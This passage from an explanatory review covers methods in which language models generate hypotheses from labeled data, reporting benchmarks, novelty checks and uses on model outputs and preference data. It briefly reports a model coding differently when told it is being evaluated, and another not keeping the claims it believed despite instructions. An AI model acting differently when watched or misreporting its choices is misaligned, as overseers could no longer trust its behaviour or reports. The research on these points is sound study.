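Recovery can also be high because the model already expects the planted patterns. In the easiest college and shoe-shopping tasks, all four models recovered more than half of the planted patterns without seeing any data. Liu and colleagues therefore made versions of the college task with reversed rules, such as admitting students who have an F in math. HypoGeniC still found the simplest reversed rules with every model except GPT-4o-mini. As the rules became more complex, the average discovery rate fell below 15 percent.

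### Covering every explanation that fits

Even without noise, several hypotheses may explain the same data equally well. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) tests whether a language model can find all of them, using small puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. In one, the model is told which parts of a network respond when one part is disturbed, and must propose cause-and-effect diagrams that fit. In another, it is shown a grid viewed from above and must propose stacks of blocks that would look the same from above.

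Chen and colleagues usually request as many answers as there are valid ones, and calculate three percentages. Validity is the share of the model's answers that fit the observations, uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier answer, and recovery is the share of all valid answers that the model found. On small puzzles, the best models scored near 100 percent on all three. On larger ones, their answers were still always valid, but they missed many of the alternatives:

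| Model | Recovery, 160 valid diagrams | Recovery, 125 valid block structures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok 4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

The models' remaining answers were repeats. Chen and colleagues show why asking again may not help. Suppose a model gives one of K favorite answers with probability α, and draws N answers independently. The expected number of different valid answers is then at most

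K + N(1 − α)

Suppose 20 of 160 valid answers account for 98 percent of a model's output. After 160 draws, it will have produced on average at most 20 + 160 × 0.02 ≈ 23 of the valid answers, and after 480 draws at most about 30. In the hardest logic puzzles, neither tripling the number of draws nor making the output more random reliably raised recovery for the three models tested.

Asking for answers of a given complexity helped only some models. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on a set of logic puzzles, and at first none found any of the complex solutions. When the researchers asked for a specific number of logical operations, four models found some. Overall recovery rose for four models and fell for three, in one case from 25.6 to 6.4 percent.

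These puzzles differ greatly from labeled texts, where hypotheses are true only on average and nobody can list them all. Still, a method that repeatedly prompts a model for hypotheses could fail in the same way, by repeating a few obvious ideas. This may be one reason so few of HypoGeniC's hypotheses were significant in a joint regression. HypotheSAEs avoids this problem when it generates features because the sparse autoencoder produces the whole list at once, though that list is also incomplete.

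### An agent that searches large tables

*Searching for What Matters* (October 2026), by researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, presents a benchmark called OpenHypBench and an agent called HypAgent. The benchmark uses tables rather than texts. The researchers took the columns and typical values of 15 public datasets on subjects such as health and finance, invented 351 causal mechanisms, and generated tables with 53 to 65 columns and 1 to 10 million rows each. The methods receive only a table and the name of the outcome.

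A hypothesis in this benchmark must be very specific, for example that customers who haven't bought anything for more than 47 days are six percentage points more likely to leave. The evaluator checks it by changing the variable in the hidden simulation and measuring the effect on the outcome in 60,000 simulated cases. The claimed effect has to be within 10 percent of the true value. A correct hypothesis counts toward precision even if it isn't one of the 351.

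HypAgent works in rounds. It fits a regression to the hypotheses it has accepted and subtracts the predictions from the outcome, so that strong effects it has already found don't dominate the search. A language model then suggests variables that might explain the remainder, r. The agent groups the values of each suggested variable T into bins and calculates

s(T) = Var(E[r | bin of T]) / Var(r)

which is the share of the remaining variance that differences between the bins explain. It takes the variable with the highest score and queries the full table for thresholds, subgroups and possible confounders before it writes the hypothesis.

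All the methods below use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code is Anthropic's general programming agent, AutoDiscovery is an agent that looks for surprising results, and XGBoost is a standard prediction method that ranks the columns for the language model.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Minutes per table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 45 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 55 |
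| XGBoost and a language model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 13 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 41 |
| Language model without code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 12 |

The model without code had surprisingly high recall, since it couldn't run any analysis to test its ideas. This may be because another Claude model, Opus 4.8, proposed the planted mechanisms, so some of them could be what a Claude model would guess from the column names. Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on whether a hypothesis matched a planted mechanism.

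HypAgent missed 172 mechanisms. It never found the relevant variable in 53 cases, described the wrong form of relationship in 87, and gave the wrong size of effect in 32. Removing the refinement step lowered its F1 from 0.49 to 0.15, a much larger drop than removing either of the other two steps caused.

Many of the hypotheses that HypotheSAEs generates from text would fail a test this strict, because they only link a property to a higher or lower label, without thresholds or conditions. A researcher could annotate the texts for 50 properties and give the table to an agent like HypAgent, but the paper doesn't include this experiment.

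### Choosing a method

With about 200 labeled texts, HypoGeniC is the better choice. Zhou and colleagues developed it with 200 training examples, and it beat HypotheSAEs on all five small tasks that Sengupta and colleagues ran. An autoencoder with 64 features, four of them active per text, would have only about 12 texts per feature to learn from. An autoencoder already trained on other texts, as in Carlson's method, might avoid this problem, but nobody seems to have compared it with HypoGeniC. The language model may predict the label just as well without hypotheses, so the researcher should also test that.

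For about 20,000 texts, HypotheSAEs is the best-supported choice for producing a long list of distinct hypotheses, and it costs little. The evidence for its broader coverage comes from its own developers. The rerun on Congress supports only the weaker claim that it predicts about as well as HypoGeniC. Someone who mainly expects differences in topic could start with BERTopic, which did nearly as well on the bills.

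**Long documents.** None of these comparisons tests document length, so any advice is a guess. An embedding has the same number of dimensions for a page as for a book, so details of long documents are likely to be lost. HypotheSAEs also cuts texts to 256 words when naming features. Dividing documents into passages seems sensible if all the passages from one document stay in the same data split. But the label may then be wrong for many passages, because a document's outcome can depend on a single page. If there are few enough documents, a model with a long context could read them whole.

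For properties of style rather than topic, the evidence is indirect but favors methods in which a language model reads the texts. Sengupta and colleagues had experts annotate 1,000 tweets and Reddit posts for ten properties. GPT-4o matched the experts' labels with an F1 of 0.79, while classification with OpenAI's large embedding model reached 0.56. The embeddings did as well as language models on topics and exclamations but much worse on sentiment, politically charged language and metaphor. HypoGeniC's largest leads over HypotheSAEs were on fictitious reviews and machine-written text, where style probably matters more than topic, but those datasets were also small. For sentence length, punctuation and other features that a program can count, ordinary code is cheaper and more accurate than either method.

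## Separating new findings from prior knowledge

A hypothesis can pass every test on held-out data without being new. It may restate the label, repeat a pattern that researchers have already measured, state something experts in the field already knew, or match what a language model would have guessed without any data. Each possibility needs its own test.

### Hypotheses that restate the label

HypoGeniC's Yelp hypothesis about disappointment with the overall dining experience nearly restates the star rating. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, it explains 67 percent of the variance in ratings by itself, while all 20 of HypoGeniC's hypotheses together explain 78 percent. Reviews that express this disappointment average 2.42 stars lower than other reviews. Reviews that mention food poisoning, a hypothesis HypotheSAEs produced, average 2.32 stars lower, but this hypothesis explains only 2 percent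 of the variance because so few reviews mention food poisoning. The published figures imply that at most about 1 percent do.

Ranking hypotheses by accuracy favors those that restate the label. In restaurant reviews, for example, disappointment will rank above food poisoning as an explanation for low ratings, because it appears in nearly all low-rated reviews and few others. Restatements can therefore push specific hypotheses out of HypoGeniC's bank, including ones like food poisoning that a restaurant owner could act on. Held-out data don't help, because a restatement is just as accurate there.

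HypotheSAEs has a milder form of the problem. Its 15 significant Yelp hypotheses include using exclamation marks to convey positive sentiment and calling the food or experience mediocre. These come close to restating the rating, but most of the others name something specific, such as dishonest business practices or rude staff.

One remedy is to prompt for specific properties that a reader could point to in the text without judging how the writer felt overall. Another is to use the validation data to find and discard hypotheses that paraphrase the label. The annotator guesses the label of each text, and the researcher compares these guesses with the annotator's verdicts on each hypothesis.

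In an invented example, the annotator guesses that 300 of 1,000 reviews have a low rating. It finds disappointment in 290 reviews, and 270 of these are among the 300. It finds rude staff in 60 reviews, and 57 of these are among the 300. Reviews with either property are nearly always guessed to have a low rating (93 percent for disappointment and 95 percent for rude staff). But disappointment appears in 90 percent of the reviews guessed to have a low rating and rude staff in only 19 percent, so only disappointment could substitute for the label.

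Researchers should discard hypotheses that only restate the label before they run the joint regression. Otherwise, the hypothesis about disappointment could make the one about rude staff fail, because the two overlap. The problem is smaller for headlines and tweets, where the label records what readers did and the text can't simply state it.

### Adding new hypotheses to known predictors

Researchers can put previously published predictors of the label and the new hypotheses in one regression. Movva and colleagues did this for two datasets.

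| Dataset | Known predictors | AUC of known predictors | Hypotheses added | AUC of both | Added hypotheses still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Counts of 300 published phrases | 0.61 | 33 | 0.74 | 28 |
| Headlines | 5 earlier hypotheses | 0.59 | 15 | 0.70 | 15 |

The phrases come from Gentzkow and colleagues' study of Congressional speech, which lists 150 typical of each party. For this test, Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the speeches and added the 33 that were significant. The five earlier hypotheses about headlines come from Batista and Ross.

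Adding HypotheSAEs' 20 headline hypotheses to the five earlier ones improves prediction a lot. The 20 alone reach a combined AUC of 0.69, and including the earlier five raises it by only about 0.01. The new set therefore seems to include most of what the earlier hypotheses captured, along with other patterns.

These results show that the hypotheses contain information that the old predictors lack. Scholars may already have known the ideas, though, because a better measure of an old idea also improves prediction. Suppose that Democrats attack oil companies more often than Republicans do, and that everyone who studies Congress knows this. The attacks correlate with party at 0.20. Counts of the phrase "oil companies" correlate with the attacks at 0.50, and an annotator's verdicts correlate with them at 0.90. If the errors in the two measures are independent, a regression of party on both measures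 across 12,000 speeches gives the verdicts a standardized coefficient of 0.17, about 17 standard errors from zero, and the phrase count a coefficient of 0.02. The hypothesis looks like a major addition even though both measures express the same idea.

A fairer way to test whether hypotheses are new is to write the old findings as sentences too and have the same annotator apply both to the texts. Movva and colleagues did this for the headlines but used phrase counts for Congress, so the headline result is better evidence of new ideas.

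The published phrases also leave out much of what people know. In Movva and colleagues' main run, the significant Congress hypotheses include criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy and of the administration's handling of the Iraq war, both more common among Democrats. Anyone who followed American politics in 2005 could have predicted these. Other hypotheses refine earlier findings. For example, a 2023 study by Robertson and colleagues found that negative words in headlines increase clicks and positive words reduce them. HypotheSAEs found that embarrassing situations and responses to offensive behavior increase clicks, while initiatives that help a community reduce them. This is more specific and therefore more useful to an editor, but it builds on a pattern researchers already knew.

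### What the model would have guessed without data

A language model has read a great deal about fake reviews and popular headlines, so it could write plausible hypotheses without using the labeled texts at all. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, tested this by removing the examples from the prompt. They used five tasks:

- distinguishing genuine from fictitious hotel reviews, with the dataset that Zhou and colleagues had used
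- distinguishing funny from unfunny Reddit posts
- distinguishing unhealthy from healthy comments in online conversations
- detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays
- predicting when GPT-4o will wrongly report whether an object is in a picture

GPT-4o wrote five hypotheses per task using each of three methods. The simplest was a single prompt with 30 labeled examples. The second added three rounds of revision, in which GPT-4o was given its hypotheses' ranking on validation data. The third was a version of HypoGeniC with 50 examples. The researchers then repeated all three with a description of the task but no examples. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

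| Method | Best hypothesis, five tasks: without / with examples | Average hypothesis, five tasks: without / with | Best hypothesis, hotel reviews: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 68.6 / 68.6 | 62.1 / 62.7 | 69.1 / 68.5 |
| Revision by ranking | 70.4 / 70.2 | 66.8 / 66.7 | 69.0 / 69.5 |
| HypoGeniC version | 68.7 / 67.2 | 63.8 / 63.0 | 69.2 / 62.4 |

The examples barely changed the averages. On hotel reviews, the HypoGeniC version did worse with the examples, although its results varied a lot between runs. Single prompts to Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave similar results. With or without examples, GPT-4o wrote that "truthful reviews often mention both positive and negative aspects of the stay".

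Even without examples in the prompt, the revision method and the HypoGeniC version used the labels to decide which hypotheses to keep, and revision raised the average accuracy from 62.1 to 66.8 percent. The labels therefore helped to select among GPT-4o's guesses, but seeing labeled examples didn't lead it to better guesses.

Liu and colleagues also altered the labels in the single prompt by randomizing them, showing examples of only one class, or reversing every label. With reversed labels, GPT-4o's best hypotheses averaged 65.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.6 percent with correct labels. When the examples were formatted differently, the averages were 67.5 and 67.9 percent. If GPT-4o had followed the reversed labels, it would have described the opposite patterns, and accuracy would have fallen to about 31 percent.

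GPT-4o didn't completely ignore the labels. Reversing them had the largest effect on hotel reviews, where it reduced accuracy by about 4.5 points. In a test that used several hypotheses at once, it changed nearly half of the hotel review predictions.

These accuracies could hide a benefit from the examples, because GPT-4o also knew the task when it applied the hypotheses. The researchers ran another test in which it judged only whether an item fit a described pattern. The best hypotheses averaged 66.9 percent accuracy without examples and 66.0 percent with them. Examples had larger effects on some individual tasks, raising accuracy from 75.6 to 80.8 percent on X-rays but lowering it from 63.1 to 57.5 percent on the task about objects in pictures.

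Labeled data could still contain new findings despite the study's results. The networks that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on hotel reviews were much more accurate than any of these hypotheses, so the labels carry a lot of information that the hypotheses don't capture. Liu and colleagues also tested only methods that prompt a model with a few dozen examples. In HypotheSAEs, the language model's expectations about what gets clicks can't affect which features the Lasso selects. They could affect only how the model names those features, and may bias the names toward familiar concepts.

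### Evidence from newer models

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the evidence about newer models comes from different tasks. Most models in *HypoBench* recovered the simplest reversed admission rules, which suggests that data can override a model's prior knowledge when the pattern is simple and clear.

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) provides the most recent evidence, using two public tables of machine learning experiments instead of labeled texts. NAS-Bench-201 records the accuracy of neural networks with different designs, and HPOBench that of networks trained with different settings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose 100 small experiments, read their results from the table and proposed ten claims about what makes networks more accurate.

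Shuffling the results lowered GPT-6 Astra's performance much more than reversing the labels lowered GPT-4o's. GPT-6 Astra's claims were true 2.6 times as often with the real results as with shuffled ones on NAS-Bench-201, and 1.6 times as often on HPOBench. It clearly used the data, but doing so didn't always make it more accurate. On NAS-Bench-201, its claims were true less often with the real results than when the researchers withheld them, although the true ones were less predictable. On the same table, the share of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5's claims that were true fell from 79 to 45 percent after it read results.

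Models evidently differ in how they use data, and these experiments don't show how any of them would handle headlines or speeches. A researcher should therefore test the model that will write the hypotheses.

### When the model has already read the dataset

Most of the datasets in this field are public. The hotel reviews date from 2011, the tweet pairs from 2014 and the Upworthy archive from 2021. A language model may have memorized some of the labeled texts, which would inflate its accuracy. Its training data may also include papers about these datasets, in which case it could generate hypotheses that repeat published findings but appear new.

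Zhou and colleagues reply to this concern with two arguments. First, their models predicted poorly when given neither examples nor hypotheses. Accuracy was 31 to 55 percent on hotel reviews and 55 to 59 percent on headlines, so the models can't have solved the tasks from memory. Second, Zhou and colleagues found no match in the literature for some of the hypotheses.

The low accuracies make it unlikely that the models had memorized the labels. They are weaker evidence that the models lacked prior knowledge of the published findings, because a model can have that knowledge without using it when asked only for a label. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o wrote a hypothesis about hotel reviews without seeing any examples, and the hypothesis was right 69 percent of the time. GPT-4o is newer than the models Zhou and colleagues used, so those models may have had less prior knowledge.

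The lowest accuracy, 31 percent for Claude 2.1 on hotel reviews, is also hard to explain by a lack of knowledge, because guessing would give about 50 percent. Unless many of its answers were unusable, the model must have detected real differences between the reviews but matched them to the wrong labels, in which case reversing every answer would give 69 percent.

The argument from the literature is better. If no one has published a hypothesis, it can be new to researchers even if the model would have proposed it without the data. The data then served to test the idea, not to suggest it. Zhou and colleagues searched Google Scholar for studies of the same datasets and compared their findings with the hypotheses. Earlier studies had already found that fictitious reviews use more emotional language and superlatives. The researchers found no earlier source for these three hypotheses:

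- Genuine reviews mention weddings or other special occasions.
- Headlines get more clicks when they frame the content in a personal or relatable way.
- Tweets get more retweets when they mention influential people or organizations.

However, a search limited to studies of these datasets is too narrow. Research on lying, advertising or rumors may contain the same ideas in other words, and a social media manager might find the hypothesis about influential people obvious.

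One hypothesis from HypoGeniC contradicts an earlier result. A 2011 study associated the word "future" with fictitious reviews, while the hypothesis associates mentions of past experiences and future travel plans with genuine ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that the word alone is ambiguous, since a reviewer might use it when vowing never to stay at the hotel again. Their explanation is plausible, but the hypothesis could also be wrong. Annotating held-out reviews for future travel plans alone would help settle the question.

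The best protection against contamination is to use private data or texts written after the model's training ended. Newer models can make the problem worse because their training data may include the papers on hypothesis generation. For example, if a model released in 2026 proposes that questions in Upworthy headlines reduce clicks, it may be repeating a finding from one of those papers.

### Papers and expert ratings

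Published papers can also be part of the method. *Literature Meets Data* (Liu et al., 2024) combines hypotheses based on theory with hypotheses based on data to get better ones. This may improve a set of hypotheses, but one taken directly from a paper isn't new. Anyone who uses such a system to look for discoveries should therefore record where each hypothesis came from. They could also remove any hypothesis that already appears in the papers.

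A literature search can't cover what experts know but haven't published, so researchers also ask experts directly. Professors rated most of the hypotheses from Sengupta and colleagues' system as novel, and experts on Congress and classrooms rated hypotheses in the study of covariates. Such ratings are hard to interpret without a baseline, and a good rating doesn't show that a hypothesis came from the data. In Liu and colleagues' study, nine people compared pairs of hypotheses and slightly preferred those that GPT-4o had written without examples. GPT-4o gave these an average novelty score of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for those based on examples.

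Optimizing for a language model's novelty ratings can make a system produce fewer true claims. Yang and Shi had a program search for instructions that would raise Claude Opus's novelty and quality ratings. The resulting instructions raised the ratings for the models they tested, but the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68 percent. For example, when Opus itself generated the claims about NAS-Bench-201, the share fell from 87 to 28 percent. The instructions banned two types of claims because experts would find them obvious, but those types were the most often true. This was only one set of instructions, so other searches might lead to a smaller drop.

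### Truth beyond what other models expect

Yang and Shi's own score gives a hypothesis credit for being both true and unexpected:

R = Σ (T − π)

For each hypothesis, T is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A panel of other language models estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true without seeing the data, and π is that estimate after it has been adjusted so that the panel's probabilities match how often such claims are true. The score R is the sum of T − π over the hypotheses. Suppose three headline hypotheses have adjusted probabilities of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20, and only the first and last are true. Then R = 0.15 − 0.60 + 0.80 = 0.35. A positive score means that more of the hypotheses were true than the panel expected.

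The tables of experiments let Yang and Shi check every claim exactly. A typical claim about NAS-Bench-201 is that a certain change to a network helps more when another part of the network has a certain setting. Of the 1,740 possible claims of this kind, 198 are true. Yang and Shi wrote down their tests and criteria before collecting the data for each stage, although they introduced R only partway through the study.

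In the baseline of the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote ten claims in response to one prompt. In the other version, it wrote 30, and a second prompt told it to keep the ten that it believed but expected other models to doubt. Over 24 runs of each version, the selection step raised R from 1.10 to 2.87 per run. The share of true claims also rose, from 79 to 83 percent. Telling Sonnet to keep the claims most likely to be true gave no such gain.

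However, a few claims account for most of the improvement. Only 93 of the 240 claims that Sonnet kept are distinct, because it repeated many claims across runs. Without the ten claims that contributed most, the gain of 1.77 falls to 0.07. It is 0.48 when the comparison uses a second batch of baseline runs. The largest contribution came from a false claim that the baseline often made and the selection step avoided. The panel had given that claim a probability of 0.97, and the claim missed the threshold for truth by only 0.07 percentage points on one of the three image datasets in the table.

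This repetition also makes the gain less certain. The 90 percent interval is 1.30 to 2.25 if only the runs vary, but it widens to between 0.38 and 3.30 if the claims vary too. The gain is no longer clearly above zero when Sonnet's own expectations replace the panel's. It is also unclear why the step works. When the researchers asked Sonnet separately how likely the claims were, it rated only 27 percent of the claims it had kept as at least 55 percent likely, compared with 45 percent of those it had rejected. Sonnet had been told to keep the claims it believed, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

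The score could be useful for labeled texts, but the panel should give separate probabilities for a higher label, a lower label and no meaningful difference. Yang and Shi at first asked only for the probability of a higher value and subtracted it from 100 percent to get the probability of a lower one. Suppose a panel gives a 20 percent chance that a property raises clicks, a 10 percent chance that it lowers them and a 70 percent chance that it makes no difference. The subtraction gives 80 percent for lower clicks, so a finding that the property lowers clicks would look expected when it should look surprising. Because of this error, the Claude models appeared to benefit from reading experimental results, and most of that benefit disappeared after the correction.

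The other precaution is to report the share of true hypotheses alongside R. When the instructions were optimized for the judge's ratings, GPT-6 Astra's R on NAS-Bench-201 rose by 1.04, while its share of true hypotheses fell from 69 to 26 percent. The false hypotheses lowered R only slightly because the panel had also doubted them.

For labeled texts, researchers would have to use the result of a held-out test in place of T, and that result can be wrong. They also couldn't adjust the panel's probabilities against a complete list of true and false claims. The panel does help with contamination. If its models were trained on the same papers as the generator, they will assign high probability to the published findings, and repeating those findings will add little to the score. But R compares a model only with other models, as Yang and Shi stress, so it doesn't measure what would surprise an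 expert.

### A procedure for checking novelty

After discarding restatements of the label, a researcher can check the remaining hypotheses in five steps:

1. **No-data run.** The language model writes hypotheses from only a description of the task. It should do this several times, since models tend to repeat their favorite ideas. The annotator then applies both sets of hypotheses to the validation texts. If its verdicts on a data-based hypothesis nearly match those on a no-data one, the model could have guessed the hypothesis. It may still be true and useful, but the researcher shouldn't credit the data with suggesting it.
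2. **Shuffled-label run.** The researcher shuffles the training labels, or randomly swaps the winner and loser in paired data, and runs the whole method again. The resulting hypotheses go through the same held-out test with the true labels, and only those with the predicted direction count. If 15 of 20 hypotheses pass after the normal run and 9 of 20 after the shuffled one, much of the method's success doesn't depend on the labels. This also works for HypotheSAEs, because the Lasso selects 20 features even when the labels are meaningless.
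3. **Regression with known predictors.** The researcher writes the published findings as sentences, and the annotator applies them to the held-out texts. A joint regression then shows which new hypotheses still add to the prediction.
4. **Literature search.** The search should cover the idea in several wordings and in neighboring fields, not just papers on the same dataset. The researcher should also record findings that contradict the hypothesis.
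5. **Expert rating.** Experts see the new hypotheses mixed with no-data hypotheses and published findings, without knowing which is which. Before seeing any results, they estimate the chance that each property goes with a higher label, a lower label or neither. Asking first matters because a finding can seem obvious to people who already know that it is true.

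## Applying the methods to data about language models

The methods also work on texts that language models wrote. The label can be which model wrote an answer, which of two answers a person preferred, or how far into training an agent was when it sent a message. For example, the hypothesis "Answers that ask for more context are more likely to come from Grok 4" describes a tendency of one model. A hypothesis about preferred answers describes what a model could learn if developers train it on those preferences.

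Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) that standard evaluations test only for behavior their designers had in mind, so they can miss unexpected changes. Model outputs are also convenient data. A researcher can give every model the same prompts, so that the texts being compared share a subject, as Upworthy's paired headlines do, and can generate new held-out texts at any time.

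### Comparing models by their answers

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues take features from a language model's internal activations instead of from a finished text embedding. Llama 3.3 70B processes each text, and a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had already trained converts the activations into 65,536 features. The autoencoder works on one token at a time, so the researchers record each feature's highest activation in the text. The text can come from any model, since Llama is used only to process it.

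As in Carlson's method, a researcher doesn't need to train anything on the new dataset. The features respond to how a text is written as well as to its subject. When Jiang and colleagues searched for output from a model stuck in a loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the features returned one that kept repeating a French phrase. But a large model has to read every text. The features also depend on the chat conversations Goodfire used for training, and searches worked best on similar material.

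To compare models, the researchers collected answers to 1,000 chat prompts and calculated how often each feature was active in each model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned the features with the largest differences, up to 200, into at most ten hypotheses. An annotator checked every answer for the property each hypothesis described. The table shows some results for three models, each compared with nine others. A model's lead is its margin over whichever of the nine had the property most often.

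| Model | Property of its answers | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Opens with an affirmation such as "Of course!" | 50.9 |
| Grok 4 | Offers further help, often at the end | 46.3 |
| Grok 4 | Asks for more context or details | 45.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Presents information in a table | 38.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Contains garbled special characters | 35.4 |

The differences are large, but the method finds only what is unusual about one model. If two of the ten models share a habit, neither stands out much. The garbled characters could come from how someone saved the answers rather than from the model. All of these models date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

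Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash writes code differently when its system prompt says it is being evaluated. With this prompt, the model stated the problem's objective more often than with no system prompt, by 23 points, and gave structured step-by-step solutions more often, by 22. But a prompt saying it was deployed in production also made it break problems into steps more often, by 18 points. Much of the change may therefore come from having any system prompt at all, so a neutral system prompt would have been a better baseline.

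### Features or prompting

The researchers compared their features with two methods based on prompting. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the answers to each prompt. One method then summarizes the lists, and the other clusters them. Hypotheses from features showed larger differences on average, but prompting also found some of the most obvious habits. In the clustering method's results, Grok 4 led by 46.1 points for closing invitations, and GPT-OSS-120B led by 34.6 points for tables. The method did much worse on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the largest difference it found was 13.1 points, for engaging opening remarks.

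In a test with known differences, a single prompt to GPT-5 did about as well as the features at describing differences in tone and better at describing differences in genre. The researchers rewrote answers in different tones and compared film descriptions from different genres. On a scale where 1 means the generated description matches the true difference, GPT-5 scored 0.78 for tone and 0.90 for genre, and the features scored 0.80 and 0.75.

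Kempf and colleagues report that an improved prompting method performs about as well as the autoencoder method and usually finds more abstract differences. Neel Nanda co-authored both papers, so this criticism doesn't come from a rival group. The quality advantage of autoencoder features seems to depend on how good the competing prompts are.

The feature-based methods use fewer tokens because Llama reads each answer once and the researcher can reuse the activations in every later comparison, whereas the prompting methods have to process the answers again. Comparing three models with nine others took 3.5 million tokens with features and 25.3 or 27.5 million with prompting. For comparisons between two sets of answers, prompting took only about twice as many tokens. These counts don't show the difference in price, because a token costs more on some models than on others.

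### Unexpected pairs in training data

Features can also show which properties occur together, with no label at all. Jiang and colleagues measure this with normalized pointwise mutual information,

NPMI = log(p₁₂ / (p₁ · p₂)) / (−log p₁₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of texts with each property and p₁₂ is the share with both. The value is 0 if the properties are independent and 1 if they occur only together. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, all 10 contain many emojis, and so do 2 other texts. The NPMI is log(0.01 / 0.00012) / (−log 0.01) = 0.96. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers keep only pairs whose names have different meanings.

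Researchers applied the method to 10,000 examples from the training data for Tulu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Features for math, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because the model that generated the examples had been told to include the sentence "I hope it is correct". The prompting method did not find this pattern.

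The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned the phrase. The model used it for problems with several parts and a named character, even in some coding tasks where it made little sense. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares the same base model, never used it. This is good evidence that the pattern in the data caused the behavior, although retraining Tulu 3 without those examples would be the cleanest test.

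### What preference data reward

Developers train many chatbots on preference data, in which a person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapt HypotheSAEs to such data. They subtract one answer's embedding from the other's and train the autoencoder on the result, rather than subtracting activations after training, as for headlines. Each feature therefore describes a way in which the answers differ. They use only 32 features per dataset, with about four active per pair.

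These features are useful even before anyone looks at the preferences, because they show what the dataset can measure. If both answers to every prompt are equally formal, the data can't reveal whether people like formality. To find what people did prefer, the researchers fit a separate regression for each feature:

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

This is a logistic regression in which z is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ keeps a feature from seeming predictive just because it is correlated with longer answers.

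The table shows some of the effects on the chance of winning. LMArena is a public site where users compare chatbots, and HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic.

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
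| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena users often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal, while the people who rated HH-RLHF did the opposite. Developers often combine such datasets, which gives the model contradictory signals. Raters also tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that these answers brought up the subject where it was irrelevant. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. A model trained on these data might still learn to avoid sustainability where it matters.

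The features capture much, but not all, of what is predictable about people's choices. They reach an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a language model fine-tuned to predict the choices. The researchers calculate that this is 67 percent of the fine-tuned model's improvement over guessing. The features also keep 84 percent of the improvement that the original embeddings allow, so more of the signal is lost in converting answers to embeddings than in converting embeddings to features. These figures exclude most math and coding questions, where the choice may depend on which answer is correct, which embeddings are unlikely to show.

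In the strongest test, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was most active. They then trained a reward model, which scores answers during a chatbot's training, on the resulting data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. Accuracy on the other questions didn't change significantly.

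This shows that the feature identified examples that strongly affect what a reward model learns. It doesn't show that people rejected the answers because they were refusals, but a model can learn the correlation either way. The benchmark result also doesn't show how a chatbot trained with this reward model would behave. For example, it might refuse harmless requests more often.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues had earlier used prompting for the same purpose in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), where a language model writes a list of principles that should allow another model to reproduce people's choices. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as this prompting method, including the one against refusals, which the prompting method missed. However, they mention another method, based on prompting and clustering, that also found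 unsafe preferences in LMArena, so finding them doesn't require an autoencoder.

### Following an agent through training

The label can also be time. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. They looked for behavior that became more or less common over 25 training steps, and generated hypotheses in three ways:

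- Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each game and then each batch of games, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the summaries.
- Google's Gemma 3 27B read the games, and a program selected features of its activations that correlated with the training step.
- A language model discarded features it had rated as uninteresting and grouped the rest by theme. For example, features for Napoleon, empires and royal titles became one hypothesis about acting like an emperor.

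Three developers of the training environment rated the hypotheses without knowing their source. Language models also compared two short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and judged which came later, once without a hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy.

| Source | Experts: helpful | Experts: clear | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
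| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) |

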